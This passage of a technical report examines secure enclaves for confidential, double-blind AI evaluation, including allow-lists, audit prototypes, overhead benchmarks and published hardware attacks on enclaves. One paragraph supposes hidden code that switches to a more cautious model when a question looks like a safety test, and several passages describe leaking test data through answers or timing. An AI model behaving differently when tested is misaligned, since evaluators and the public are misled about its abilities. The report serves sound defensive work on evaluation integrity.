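These measures stop the cloud host from reading the weights or the questions, but the developer and the evaluator can still steal from each other. The inference code needs the questions in readable form, and the chip doesn't prevent that code from sending them to the developer's own server. Similarly, grading code that can read the weights file could copy it out.

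Trask and colleagues start from a simpler case, the Millionaires' Problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation report and enter their balances. This works because the program contains no secrets, so both can see that it does nothing else with the numbers.

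In an AI test, the inference code and the grading method may be secret, so Trask and colleagues combine three restrictions. Nothing runs until both parties have approved it. The enclave's operating system has no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its builders remove or tightly limit applications' ability to send messages out. Hidden code may call only functions on an allow-list.

The allow-list works because programs are built from smaller functions, down to basic operations such as adding two tables of numbers, which nobody regards as a trade secret. The developer's secrets are the order in which it combines these operations and the sizes of the tables. The developer can black out the lines that reveal them, and a software library called syft-restrict attests that the hidden lines call only approved functions. These functions come from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX and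 calculate without using the network. The evaluator can black out parts of its grading code under the same rule.

### What the allow-list rules out and what it leaves open

If no function on the list can send data out or store it where another program will send it out, no combination of them can either. This rules out the obvious ways to steal data, such as a hidden connection to the developer's server or a log file that somebody collects later. The evaluator can be sure of this without learning how the model works.

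The argument depends on a strict check. Most of this code is written in Python, which lets a running program change what a function's name refers to, so the check has to cover the function that actually runs and not just its name. PyTorch's function for loading saved files can, in its unrestricted mode, execute code hidden in the file. A list of approved functions would offer no protection if it allowed either reassigned names or unrestricted loading. The approved functions must also be free of exploitable bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include flaws in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and errors in reading input data, among the ways to compromise an enclave.

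An allow-list also doesn't limit what goes into the approved output. Hidden code that only adds and multiplies can still write the questions into the model's answers. In the standard job, the answers contain 200,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes at two bytes each, and the questions take about 600 kilobytes. A developer that received the answers could therefore recover most of the test. An average score over 1,000 right-or-wrong questions has only 1,001 possible values, so it can carry less than ten bits.

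The weights are much safer from this trick because they are so large. At 400 kilobytes a run, an evaluator would need about 40,000 runs to copy out 16 gigabytes. So it is reasonable to give the evaluator the answers and the developer at most a score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in the Gemini pilot only AVERI, the evaluator, decrypted and graded the answers from its run.

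Running time can also carry information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists both timing and data hidden in network message headers among the channels that remain open when inspectors check only hashes of the traffic. An allow-list of functions doesn't close the timing channel either. Suppose the hidden code performs a needless multiplication whenever the next bit of a question is 1. If the host could detect this delay once per token, the standard job would leak 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, enough for about 40 of the 1,000 questions. The host would need very precise measurements, but the danger is real when the host and the developer are the same company. Making every step take the same time would narrow the channel but slow the job somewhat.

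Trask and colleagues believe that combining redacted code with allow-lists can give each party confidence that the test is correct as well as secret, but the allow-list itself helps only with secrecy. The hidden inference code could contain two models and switch to the more cautious one when a question looks like a safety test, and the hidden grading code could give every answer half marks. The allow-list would permit both tricks because they need only arithmetic and comparisons. If the parties committed to their code in advance, an arbitrator can later read the redacted lines and look for such tricks.

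The allow-list is also hard to apply in practice because leading developers write many of their own functions to make models faster, and these are not in any open library. In the Gemini pilot, the team judged that replacing Google's proprietary functions would take too much work, so the parties could not inspect or allow-list all the code. AVERI accepted the set-up knowing this. The full allow-list is therefore still a proposal for leading proprietary models.

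### The procedure from preparation to shutdown

Trask and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure, and their overview diagram adds the shutdown. The procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software as handling the submission, approval and execution of each party's code and files.

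1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares its questions and evaluation code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One party rents a GPU enclave and starts it with a suitable operating system, drivers and PySyft. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party, working from its own computer, asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
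4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the parties upload mock assets: a fake model or a fake test with the same format as the real one. Each downloads the other's mock and uses it to finish its own code. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real files and its code, with secret lines blacked out. PySyft runs nothing without the approval of both.
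6. Each party reads the other's code, together with syft-restrict's statement about the hidden lines, and approves or rejects it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed when they submitted the code.
8. The hosting party shuts the enclave down. The chip destroys the memory key, which makes anything left in memory unreadable.

The mock assets matter because nobody can write a working test for a model without seeing its interface. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the process in the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. A researcher at either organisation could write the test code against invented data in the right format, then submit it with explicit policies on the permitted inputs, the outputs and the conditions of the run. Both organisations reviewed and signed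 the code, and a shared log recorded every action in the project.

In the eight steps above, the real files enter the enclave before the parties approve the code, so keeping them secret depends on PySyft blocking unapproved code. In the 2024 trial, the files moved only after approval, and MINT Research describes the same order for the Gemini pilot. This order is safer and has little downside, because the parties can use the mock assets to review the code.

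The report in step 3 covers PySyft and the layers beneath it, but not the code that the parties upload afterwards, so they depend on PySyft to run exactly the code they approved. The procedure also gives outsiders no signed record that connects the score to particular files. The commitments from the previous stage could be used to create one. The developer would send the enclave its salt r_M along with the weights, and the enclave would recompute c_M and rebuild the hash tree of the questions. It would then put both values into a final attestation report, along with the score and the hashes of the code.

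A developer that hosts the enclave and sees the test going badly could switch the enclave off and blame a technical fault. The register of runs would at least make the interruption visible.

### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a system that publishes a signed record of this kind (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). They call the test an audit. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the audit code and the data, which the developer never sees. The audit enclave then starts, generates a fresh key pair and publishes an attestation report. After checking the report, the developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and data.

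The enclave runs the model and the audit code inside a further sandbox, which prevents them from interfering with the program that takes the measurements. The audit code produces a single combined result, which the enclave publishes in a public log with an attestation that refers to the hashes of the model and the audit. The enclave then terminates. The developer relies on the sandbox and the limited output instead of reviewing the auditor's code, as it would under the double-blind procedure.

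The record can also cover two optional stages. Before the audit, an enclave can compress the developer's model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. After the audit, another enclave can serve the model to customers and attach to each answer evidence that it came from the audited model.

According to the paper's text, the attestation binds the model and the audit to the result, but the pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the audit to the signing step. A working system must also sign the score, or somebody could attach a different score to a valid signature. Schnabl and colleagues say they left out other necessary details, such as protection against replayed messages.

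The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology, which offered no GPU. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same size as the model in the standard job. To fit it into memory, the team compressed each weight to about 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (news articles to summarize), and ToxicChat (user messages, some of them attempts to provoke harmful answers). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on two Amazon machines without an enclave, and an uncompressed 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

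| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

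The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent compared with the same number of cores outside it. It doubled the price because the team had to rent an eight-core machine, and the enclave used only four of the cores. The lack of a GPU slowed the model far more. At 1.84 tokens a second, writing the answers for the standard job would take about 30 hours, plus the time to read the questions. The GPU would write the same number of tokens in less than 17 minutes.

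Schnabl and colleagues report prices of $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for GPU inference, a ratio of about 48. They state the ratio as 21.7, which fits the $2.61 price of the four-core machine without an enclave, so their figure apparently omits the cost of the enclave. They expect a version with confidential GPUs to have an overhead as small as five times, but they did not build one.

The enclave does not appear to have affected the scores. The three runs of the compressed model differ by up to four points on MMLU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model chooses words. With 500 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The larger gap between these runs and the GPU version comes from the compression and a difference in how much text the model could process. Answer formatting may explain part of that gap, since the enclave's accuracy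 rises to 57.4 per cent when the team excludes answers that its program could not read.

This gap matters for the optional compression stage. Schnabl and colleagues want to let a developer serve the full model while relying on an audit of the compressed one. The signed statement proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that they behave alike. A customer who reads 51.4 per cent in the public log would underestimate a full model that scores 58.9 per cent. Such an underestimate could be serious in a test for dangerous abilities.

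Schnabl and colleagues claim six security properties. The attestation identifies the model and the approved version of the audit. The weights and the audit data stay confidential. The public can rebuild the enclave's software and check it against the published hashes. Each customer session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory. Each answer to a customer carries proof of its origin. The design assumes attackers who can intercept and alter network traffic, copy memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state or observe side effects such as timing. It does not cover attacks that only block the service.

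Schnabl and colleagues argue for these claims from the design and the enclave's guarantees, without a formal proof or a trial attack on the prototype. The one remaining leak they acknowledge is that a customer may still be able to extract information about the model by asking it questions. The public log also contains plain hashes of the model, so outsiders can tell when a developer submits the same file twice.

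Users also have to trust Amazon, which supplies the enclave technology and runs the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the chip manufacturer and the cloud host do not collude, but this argument does not apply when one company is both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a score harder to forge, but it also puts the secrets in more enclaves, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak the secrets.

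A Nitro enclave has no permanent storage and keeps its files in memory, so it can need several times as much memory as its software image takes up. The prototype therefore loaded the weights after starting, which took up to two minutes. The team also skipped any prompt too long for the model's settings. A real audit would have to report skipped prompts, because leaving out the longest questions could change the score.

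### ManaTEE and the confidential inference paper

TikTok began ManaTEE, an open-source system, in 2024, and it now belongs to the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes a developer that wants to prove a model's performance to a partner or a regulator without handing over the model. Both sides agree on an evaluation script, which can be a standard public benchmark. The enclave runs it and signs the results together with hashes of the model and the script.

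This design keeps the weights secret but not the test, so it needs no redacted code. Sun and Choi also say that even a malicious script could not extract the model. This holds only if something limits the script's output, because a script with access to the weights could otherwise print them. They say the report's nonce field contains a hash of the model. That hash is the same in every run, so a reader needs an additional random number to check that a report is new.

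The paper by Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic covers services that answer customers' prompts, but its design also suits a test. The enclave contains a general-purpose loader with no secrets, and every party can inspect its source code. The weights and architecture enter later as encrypted data, which is another way to hide a model's design from an evaluator. If the loader can carry out only a fixed set of harmless operations, it has the same effect as an allow-list, and the evaluator doesn't have to approve any blacked-out code. Like the Gemini pilot, this design would have difficulty with a model that needs the developer's own special functions.

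Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss at length where the key management service should run. The cloud company's service is the most convenient option, but an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights without any enclave. Running the service on the developer's machines avoids this risk, but it is difficult to write code that checks attestation reports correctly. The service can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a RAND report on securing model weights as effectively requiring this arrangement for models whose theft would be most dangerous. It is hard to build on some current enclaves because they lose their memory, including the key, whenever they stop.

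## What enclaves cost and how large a test they can hold

Trask and colleagues attribute their figure of less than 5 per cent overhead to a post by NVIDIA, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The text of that post contains no such percentage and no test of a language model. According to the post, the GPU calculates and uses its own memory at normal speed, because both work on unencrypted data. The link between the main processor and the GPU slows to roughly 4 gigabytes a second, because the processor has to encrypt everything that crosses it. NVIDIA concluded that a program runs at close to normal speed if it does a lot of calculation for each byte of input. Language models do, since an 8-billion-weight model performs about 5 trillion operations to read a 300-token question, which is little more than a kilobyte of text.

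A measurement that matches the figure appeared a year later. In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2024) ran three models with confidential mode on and off and reported an overhead below 5 per cent for most typical queries. Most of the team worked at Phala, a confidential computing company. Llama-3.1-8B, the size of the model in the standard job, lost 6.9 per cent of its speed when it answered one request at a time and 3.2 per cent when the GPU was fully loaded. A 70-billion-weight model had no measurable slowdown, but this is weak evidence because the model, which the team had compressed, wrote only 2.5 tokens a second, a twenty-eighth of the speed of their 14-billion-weight model. At that speed, almost any fixed delay would be too small to notice.

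### Later measurements

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) broadly confirmed the early result, with losses of 4.4 to 7.5 per cent for Llama 2 7B on an H100. Several studies from 2026 found much larger losses.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot. Confidential computing slowed Mistral-7B from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, a loss of 15 per cent, and slowed Qwen3-30B-A3B by 17 per cent. (The paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the slower speed.) Larger models usually lose less speed than smaller ones, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it gives the GPU less work per token than Mistral-7B does.

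*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports overheads of 35 to 63 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200. These are probably also percentages of the slower speed, since the delay between tokens rose by a similar 35 to 74 per cent. If so, the enclave reduced normal speed by 26 to 39 per cent.

On the newer Blackwell GPUs, the performance loss depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured losses of 34 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-8B with unmodified serving software. With modified software, a 72-billion-weight model typically lost about 1 per cent, and at worst 6.5 per cent. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found losses of 1 to 28 per cent in its main tests, and one configuration ran 2.4 times slower. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (NVIDIA, 2026) advertises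 up to 98 per cent of normal performance, based on tests with updated software in which a 397-billion-weight model lost 1 to 7.5 per cent.

| Study | GPU | Model | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3–7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15%, 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | probably 26–39% |
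| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified software | B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | about 1% |
| Yin and Wang, main tests | B300 | Several | 1–28% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1–8% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both pairs have a commercial interest in reporting low losses, which makes the high losses they report for standard software more believable. Yin and Wang caution that most of their numbers come from single runs.

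The older figures don't carry over to newer hardware. Yin and Wang measured a performance loss of about 10 per cent on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 per cent on the much faster B300 with the same workload. A faster GPU shortens the calculation but not the encrypted exchange with the processor, so the exchange takes up a larger share of the total time.

### Where the time goes

A GPU cannot read the enclave's memory directly, so the encrypted data passes through a shared buffer. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8 per cent of normal speed, but ordinary transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second.

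The weights cross this link only once, but the processor and the GPU also exchange small messages for every token. The processor sends the GPU a series of instructions, or launches, and reads back the token that the model has chosen. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. With n launches per step, the extra time is

$$d \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

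vLLM, a common program for serving models, makes about 185 launches per step. The formula predicts an increase of 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. The processor can avoid most of this delay by recording the launches and submitting them together. In a simplified test with 181 launches, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without recording and 1.04 times as long with it.

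Copying tokens back from the GPU causes a separate delay. Serving software normally copies one token to the CPU while the GPU works on the next, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed most of the delay.

In Yin and Wang's tests, by contrast, the launches made no difference. They traced nearly all of a 1.56-second slowdown to 1,138 small copies from the processor to the GPU, each of which took 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. The two pairs of researchers used different GPUs and software, so each explanation may be right for its own system. Software can avoid much of the slowdown. Yin and Wang raised the speed in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second by switching off one scheduling option, compared with 4,522 in normal mode.

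The fixed delay also explains why the overhead usually falls for large models. If a step normally takes time t, the delay d makes up d/(t + d) of the new total. A delay of 2.28 milliseconds is a third of the 6.79-millisecond step, but less than 5 per cent if a larger model, or a larger group of questions processed together, needs 45 milliseconds without the delay. Longer answers also lower the overhead because they spread the extra wait before the first token over more tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, confidential mode lengthened the wait for the first token by 19 per cent and the gaps between later tokens by 8 per cent.

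### The cost of the standard job

At the speeds Zhu and colleagues measured on a fully loaded H100, 1,000 requests take 53 seconds normally and 55 in confidential mode. Their requests came from real chats, so their lengths differ from those in the standard job. On Asad and Grunseid's B200 with unmodified software, writing 200,000 tokens takes 18 seconds normally and 29 in confidential mode. Confidential mode should add very little time to the multiple-choice version, because almost all of that job is reading the questions, which is mostly calculation inside the GPU.

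Loading the model can take longer than running the test. At 4 gigabytes a second, the standard job's 16 gigabytes of weights would cross the link in four seconds, but common loading software is much slower. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model in confidential mode with vLLM's default method, and 8.4 seconds after they spread the transfer over several encrypted channels prepared in advance. At the default method's rate, the standard job's weights would take about 72 seconds to load.

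Attestation is quick. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds to attest the processor and GPU together, although they ran the verification service on the same machine and skipped some checks that the service did not yet support.

Even with the slow loader and unmodified software, the standard job would therefore take less than two minutes on a B200, plus the time to start the virtual machine. At an assumed $10 an hour, that costs about 30 cents. Trask and colleagues also found that the machine's overhead mattered less than legal agreements and code review.

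### Enclaves without a GPU

An evaluator can also run the model on an ordinary processor. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 on Intel servers and found that a TDX enclave reduced speed by 5.5 to 10.7 per cent on one processor, and by 12 to 24 per cent when the model was spread over two processors in the same server. With SGX, Intel's older technology, the overhead reached 230 per cent because its software does not account for which memory belongs to which processor. The Attestable Audits prototype, on different hardware, slowed by about as much as TDX did on one processor.

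For small jobs, a CPU enclave can be cheaper than a GPU enclave. When Chrapek and colleagues gave the model one request at a time, the GPU enclave cost up to twice as much per token, but the two cost the same at 128 simultaneous requests. A test can submit its questions in large batches, so the GPU will usually be the better choice. However, the CPU has a security advantage because it encrypts its main memory, which the H100 GPU does not do.

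### Models that need several GPUs

An 80-gigabyte H100 could hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, with no room left for the calculation. Larger models need several GPUs, which normally divide the work within each layer and exchange partial results. These results depend on both the weights and the questions, so the links between the GPUs also need protection.

The H100 does not encrypt NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. A confidential job on several H100s has to send data between them through the main processor, or reserve a whole group of connected GPUs and treat their links as private. The B200 and B300 servers encrypt NVLink and, according to NVIDIA, support confidential jobs on up to eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's eight B200s have 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each.

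Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-weight model on these eight GPUs. With questions of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, confidential mode slowed the model by about 3 per cent. With answers of 256 tokens, the slowdown rose to 14 per cent. The GPUs exchange far more data while reading a question than while writing one token, and reading is a larger share of the work when answers are short. The standard job's 200-token answers are closer to the shorter setting. On four GPUs, the slowdown with long answers was only 1.5 per cent and the model kept 94 per cent of its eight-GPU speed, so it is best to use no more GPUs than the model needs.

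The host still controls the connections between GPUs when the links are encrypted. Yin and Wang point out that software on the host programs the switches between the GPUs, and that the attestation report covers neither this software nor the routes it sets. If the developer is also the host, the evaluator has to trust the developer with these connections.

Spreading a model over several machines is much harder. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through the CPU at each end. Chrapek and colleagues cite speeds of about 3 gigabytes a second for such transfers, compared with 40 without confidential mode, and encrypting the network traffic can slow them further. A new standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards join the enclave directly, but Asad and Grunseid's hardware and drivers did not yet support it. None of these studies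 measured a model running across machines. Trask and colleagues expect leading models to need clusters of machines and name this as their next step.

The hardware available to rent is also limited. Wang and colleagues note that Google's confidential H100 service requires a machine type with a single GPU. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced that H100 support was generally available in Confidential Space, the system used for the Gemini pilot, but confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000 were still in preview.

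Few companies other than NVIDIA make AI accelerators with enclaves. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues described NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs as the only ones entering large-scale use, and Schambach and colleagues list only one other accelerator maker, Graphcore. A developer whose model runs on unsupported chips would have to adapt the model to supported chips and show that it still gives equivalent answers.

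### Tests of agents

Tests made of single questions fit easily in an enclave because nothing has to leave it before the result is ready. Conversations also fit easily if a script or a second model inside the enclave plays the other speaker.

An agent test gives the model a task and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it act over many steps. Any request to an outside service carries data out of the enclave, so dishonest inference code could hide the test question in web searches. Twenty searches of 50 tokens each hold about 4,000 bytes of text, more than three times the size of a 300-token question. Encryption protects the searches in transit, but the search company still reads them.

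The parties can avoid this by moving the tools inside the enclave. Chrapek and colleagues ran a complete document search system, including its database, in a TDX enclave and found a slowdown of 6 to 7 per cent. They didn't test an agent, but the result suggests that an evaluator could include a frozen collection of web pages without slowing the test much. A hacking test could similarly include its target computers. Tests run this way would not measure how well a model copes with the live internet.

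The model may also write and run its own programs, which neither party can approve in advance. These programs need a sandbox that blocks access to the weights, the reference answers and the network. EnclaveX can help keep the other components apart because it measures each application inside the virtual machine separately and releases keys to each one individually. This added about 15 milliseconds to attestation. Schambach and colleagues built it to protect data from administrators who can log in to the virtual machine, but it could also keep the reference answers from a tool server.

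If a task needs the live internet, the enclave could send requests through a gateway that permits only certain sites and records the traffic for both parties. The requests would still reveal something about the test to the sites' operators, so this suits tasks whose subject isn't secret.

Confidential mode may also slow agents more than single questions. While an agent waits for a tool, the server may move the model's stored record of the conversation out of the GPU to make room for other tasks. In Yin and Wang's test, the wait after restoring the record rose from 405 milliseconds to 935 in confidential mode. Changing the scheduling option cut it to 413.

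The Gemini pilot used sets of prompts, some about cyberattacks, so it did not test any of these arrangements. Trask and colleagues mention testing the hacking skills of highly advanced models only as a future possibility.

### Tests that read or change the model's internals

Some evaluators examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. They might use a probe, a small classifier, to try to detect from the activations whether the model believes its own answer. Trask and colleagues list probes among the tests that currently require direct access to the weights. Confidential mode disables the GPU's profiling tools, but a program inside the enclave can still read activations as ordinary data.

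The difficulty is what the evaluator may take out. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes each, the activations for the 500,000 tokens in the standard job would fill 131 gigabytes, eight times as much as the weights. They could also reveal the weights. Suppose an evaluator records the inputs and outputs of one matrix multiplication for 4,096 tokens and puts them in the columns of two matrices, X and Y. If the inputs are linearly independent, the evaluator can calculate the secret weight matrix W directly:

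$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

The probe should therefore run inside the enclave and release only its result. A yes or no for each of 1,000 questions takes 125 bytes, and an overall accuracy takes less. This works for a finished probe but is awkward for exploratory research, where the evaluator uses each result to decide what to examine next and would need the developer's approval for each new program.

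The evaluator's code must also specify which activations to read, which normally requires knowing the model's layers. Trask and colleagues plan to use "deferred execution frameworks" that hide the architecture, but they have not yet reported a trial.

An evaluator may also want to train the model further, for example to see what it can do once it no longer refuses requests. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs in confidential mode. The retrained weights would have to stay in the enclave, since they contain nearly everything the developer wants to protect.

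## How enclaves fail and who has to be trusted

Anyone who accepts a score from an enclave is trusting several organisations. The chip manufacturer has to keep its signing keys secret and write firmware that measures software correctly. The cloud host has to prevent tampering with the machine. The attestation service, which the cloud host often runs, has to check signatures honestly and reject chips with known flaws. The guest software, meaning everything that runs inside the enclave, must have no bug that lets an attacker in. The reviewers who approved the code must have caught anything harmful in it.

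Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that outsiders find it hard to verify how far a cloud company restricts its own operators, though an independent firm has checked this for Amazon's Nitro system.

The guest software includes parts that neither the developer nor the evaluator chose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, examines the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine on Google's cloud. Google publishes this firmware and signs its measurements but doesn't publish the source code, so customers can confirm that they received Google's firmware but not what it does. The host also supplies configuration tables containing small programs, which the guest's operating system runs with access to its private memory. According to the post, Google signs no reference values for these tables, so Google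 could use them to add a backdoor without attacking the chip. The argument that every customer gets the same firmware from Intel or AMD doesn't apply to these layers, because the cloud company supplies them.

### Attacks that need access to the machine

A server's memory modules are separate from its processor, and someone with physical access to the machine can reach the wiring that carries data to them. The enclave encrypts this data, but current server chips use weaker encryption than Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that this change raised the maximum protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte but removed protection against altered or replayed data.

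If the processor stores value v at address a under key k, the memory receives

$$c = E_k(a, v)$$

This encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext c. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting c, and can sometimes work out a secret key while the enclave is using it. The encryption also lacks freshness, meaning that an old c still decrypts correctly and the processor cannot detect that the value is out of date.

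The 2024 BadRAM attack made two addresses refer to the same memory. Wilke, one of its authors, writes in a doctoral thesis that brief access to the memory modules was enough to forge attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP, but that Intel's SGX and TDX had defences against the attack.

Battering RAM followed in 2025. It used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, which KU Leuven (2025) priced at under 50 euros. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the interposer behaves normally when the server starts and can be switched to malicious behavior later. The attack worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025) reports that the researchers recovered readable data from an SGX enclave and got an AMD processor to produce a valid attestation for a virtual machine with a backdoor. KU Leuven had told Intel and AMD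 in advance, and both prepared security advisories for the day of publication.

Two other attacks from 2025 stole the keys that sign attestation reports. WireTap needed 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract one from an SGX server with DDR4 memory, according to *Physical integrity*. TEE.fail did the same on newer DDR5 servers in about 15 minutes with similarly priced equipment. Chuang and colleagues, who bought their equipment second-hand, note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

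The Intel machine they attacked had every available update. With its key, they could sign reports for software running with no protection, and Intel's verification accepted a report containing nonsensical measurements. They also passed NVIDIA's check of the GPU by presenting an attestation from a different computer. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine, but not the processor's own attestation key.

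De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went further in *DDRop*, using an interposer built from $159 of parts. It makes the memory ignore chosen writes, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker prepared. They didn't need to steal a key, because a genuine Intel chip signed a false measurement. In TDX's default mode, they could also read another customer's virtual machine and then restore it, leaving no trace. TDX's stronger optional mode prevents that, but attackers can still falsify the measurement of their own virtual machine. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD.

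Intel and AMD reply that these products are not designed to defend against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop. However, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats without comment a custody company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

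### Attacks through the host's software

Several attacks published in 2026 require only control of the software that manages the machine, not physical access to it. Enclaves are designed to withstand such attacks, so manufacturers treat them as faults to repair. Most of them affect AMD products.

Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that a malicious host can shift the stack pointer, which a protected program uses to find its working data. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that they used the flaw to recover a private key and run their own code inside the virtual machine with full privileges. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released updates for its main server processors in July and October 2025, before the details became public.

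AMD's security processor sets up a table that records the owner of each part of memory. In April 2026, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich described in *FABRICKED* a way to make the processor proceed as if it had set up the table when it had not. They could then read and change the victim's memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack worked every time. AMD issued firmware updates.

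Another ETH Zurich attack, *Mior* (2026), achieves the same result by a different method, and the fix for Fabricked does not stop it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports success in all 1,000 attempts to read and change a virtual machine's memory on one recent AMD server processor. The team also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. The attacker must control the host's start-up firmware (the BIOS) and a device such as a graphics card, which is hard for an intruder but not for the machine's owner. AMD's own rules for SEV-SNP treat the BIOS as untrusted, so the company cannot dismiss Mior as out of scope.

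*SKYFALL*, published in the same week, describes how the host can sample data that a protected virtual machine leaves inside the processor. The attack exposes secrets but does not allow forgery. The team recovered a disk-encryption key, although it had altered the test machine to pause while the key was exposed. The team says a real attacker could reach the same moment with an existing technique.

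Intel's TDX has leaks of this kind too. AMD's *TDXRay* summarises a tool that traces which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, without reading the contents. The trace could reveal something about a secret test's questions if the program that prepares them reads different parts of memory for different words. AMD considers such traces a known limitation and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on the secret data.

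### Leaked secrets and invented scores

The attacks since 2025 differ in whether they expose secrets, falsify attestation reports, or do both.

| Attack | Hardware | Access and parts | Exposes secrets | Falsifies reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Machine; under €50 | Yes, on SGX | Yes, on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Machine; under $1,000 | Yes | Yes, with a stolen key |
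| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Machine; under $1,000 | Yes | Yes, with a stolen Intel key |
| StackWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | Yes | Not shown |
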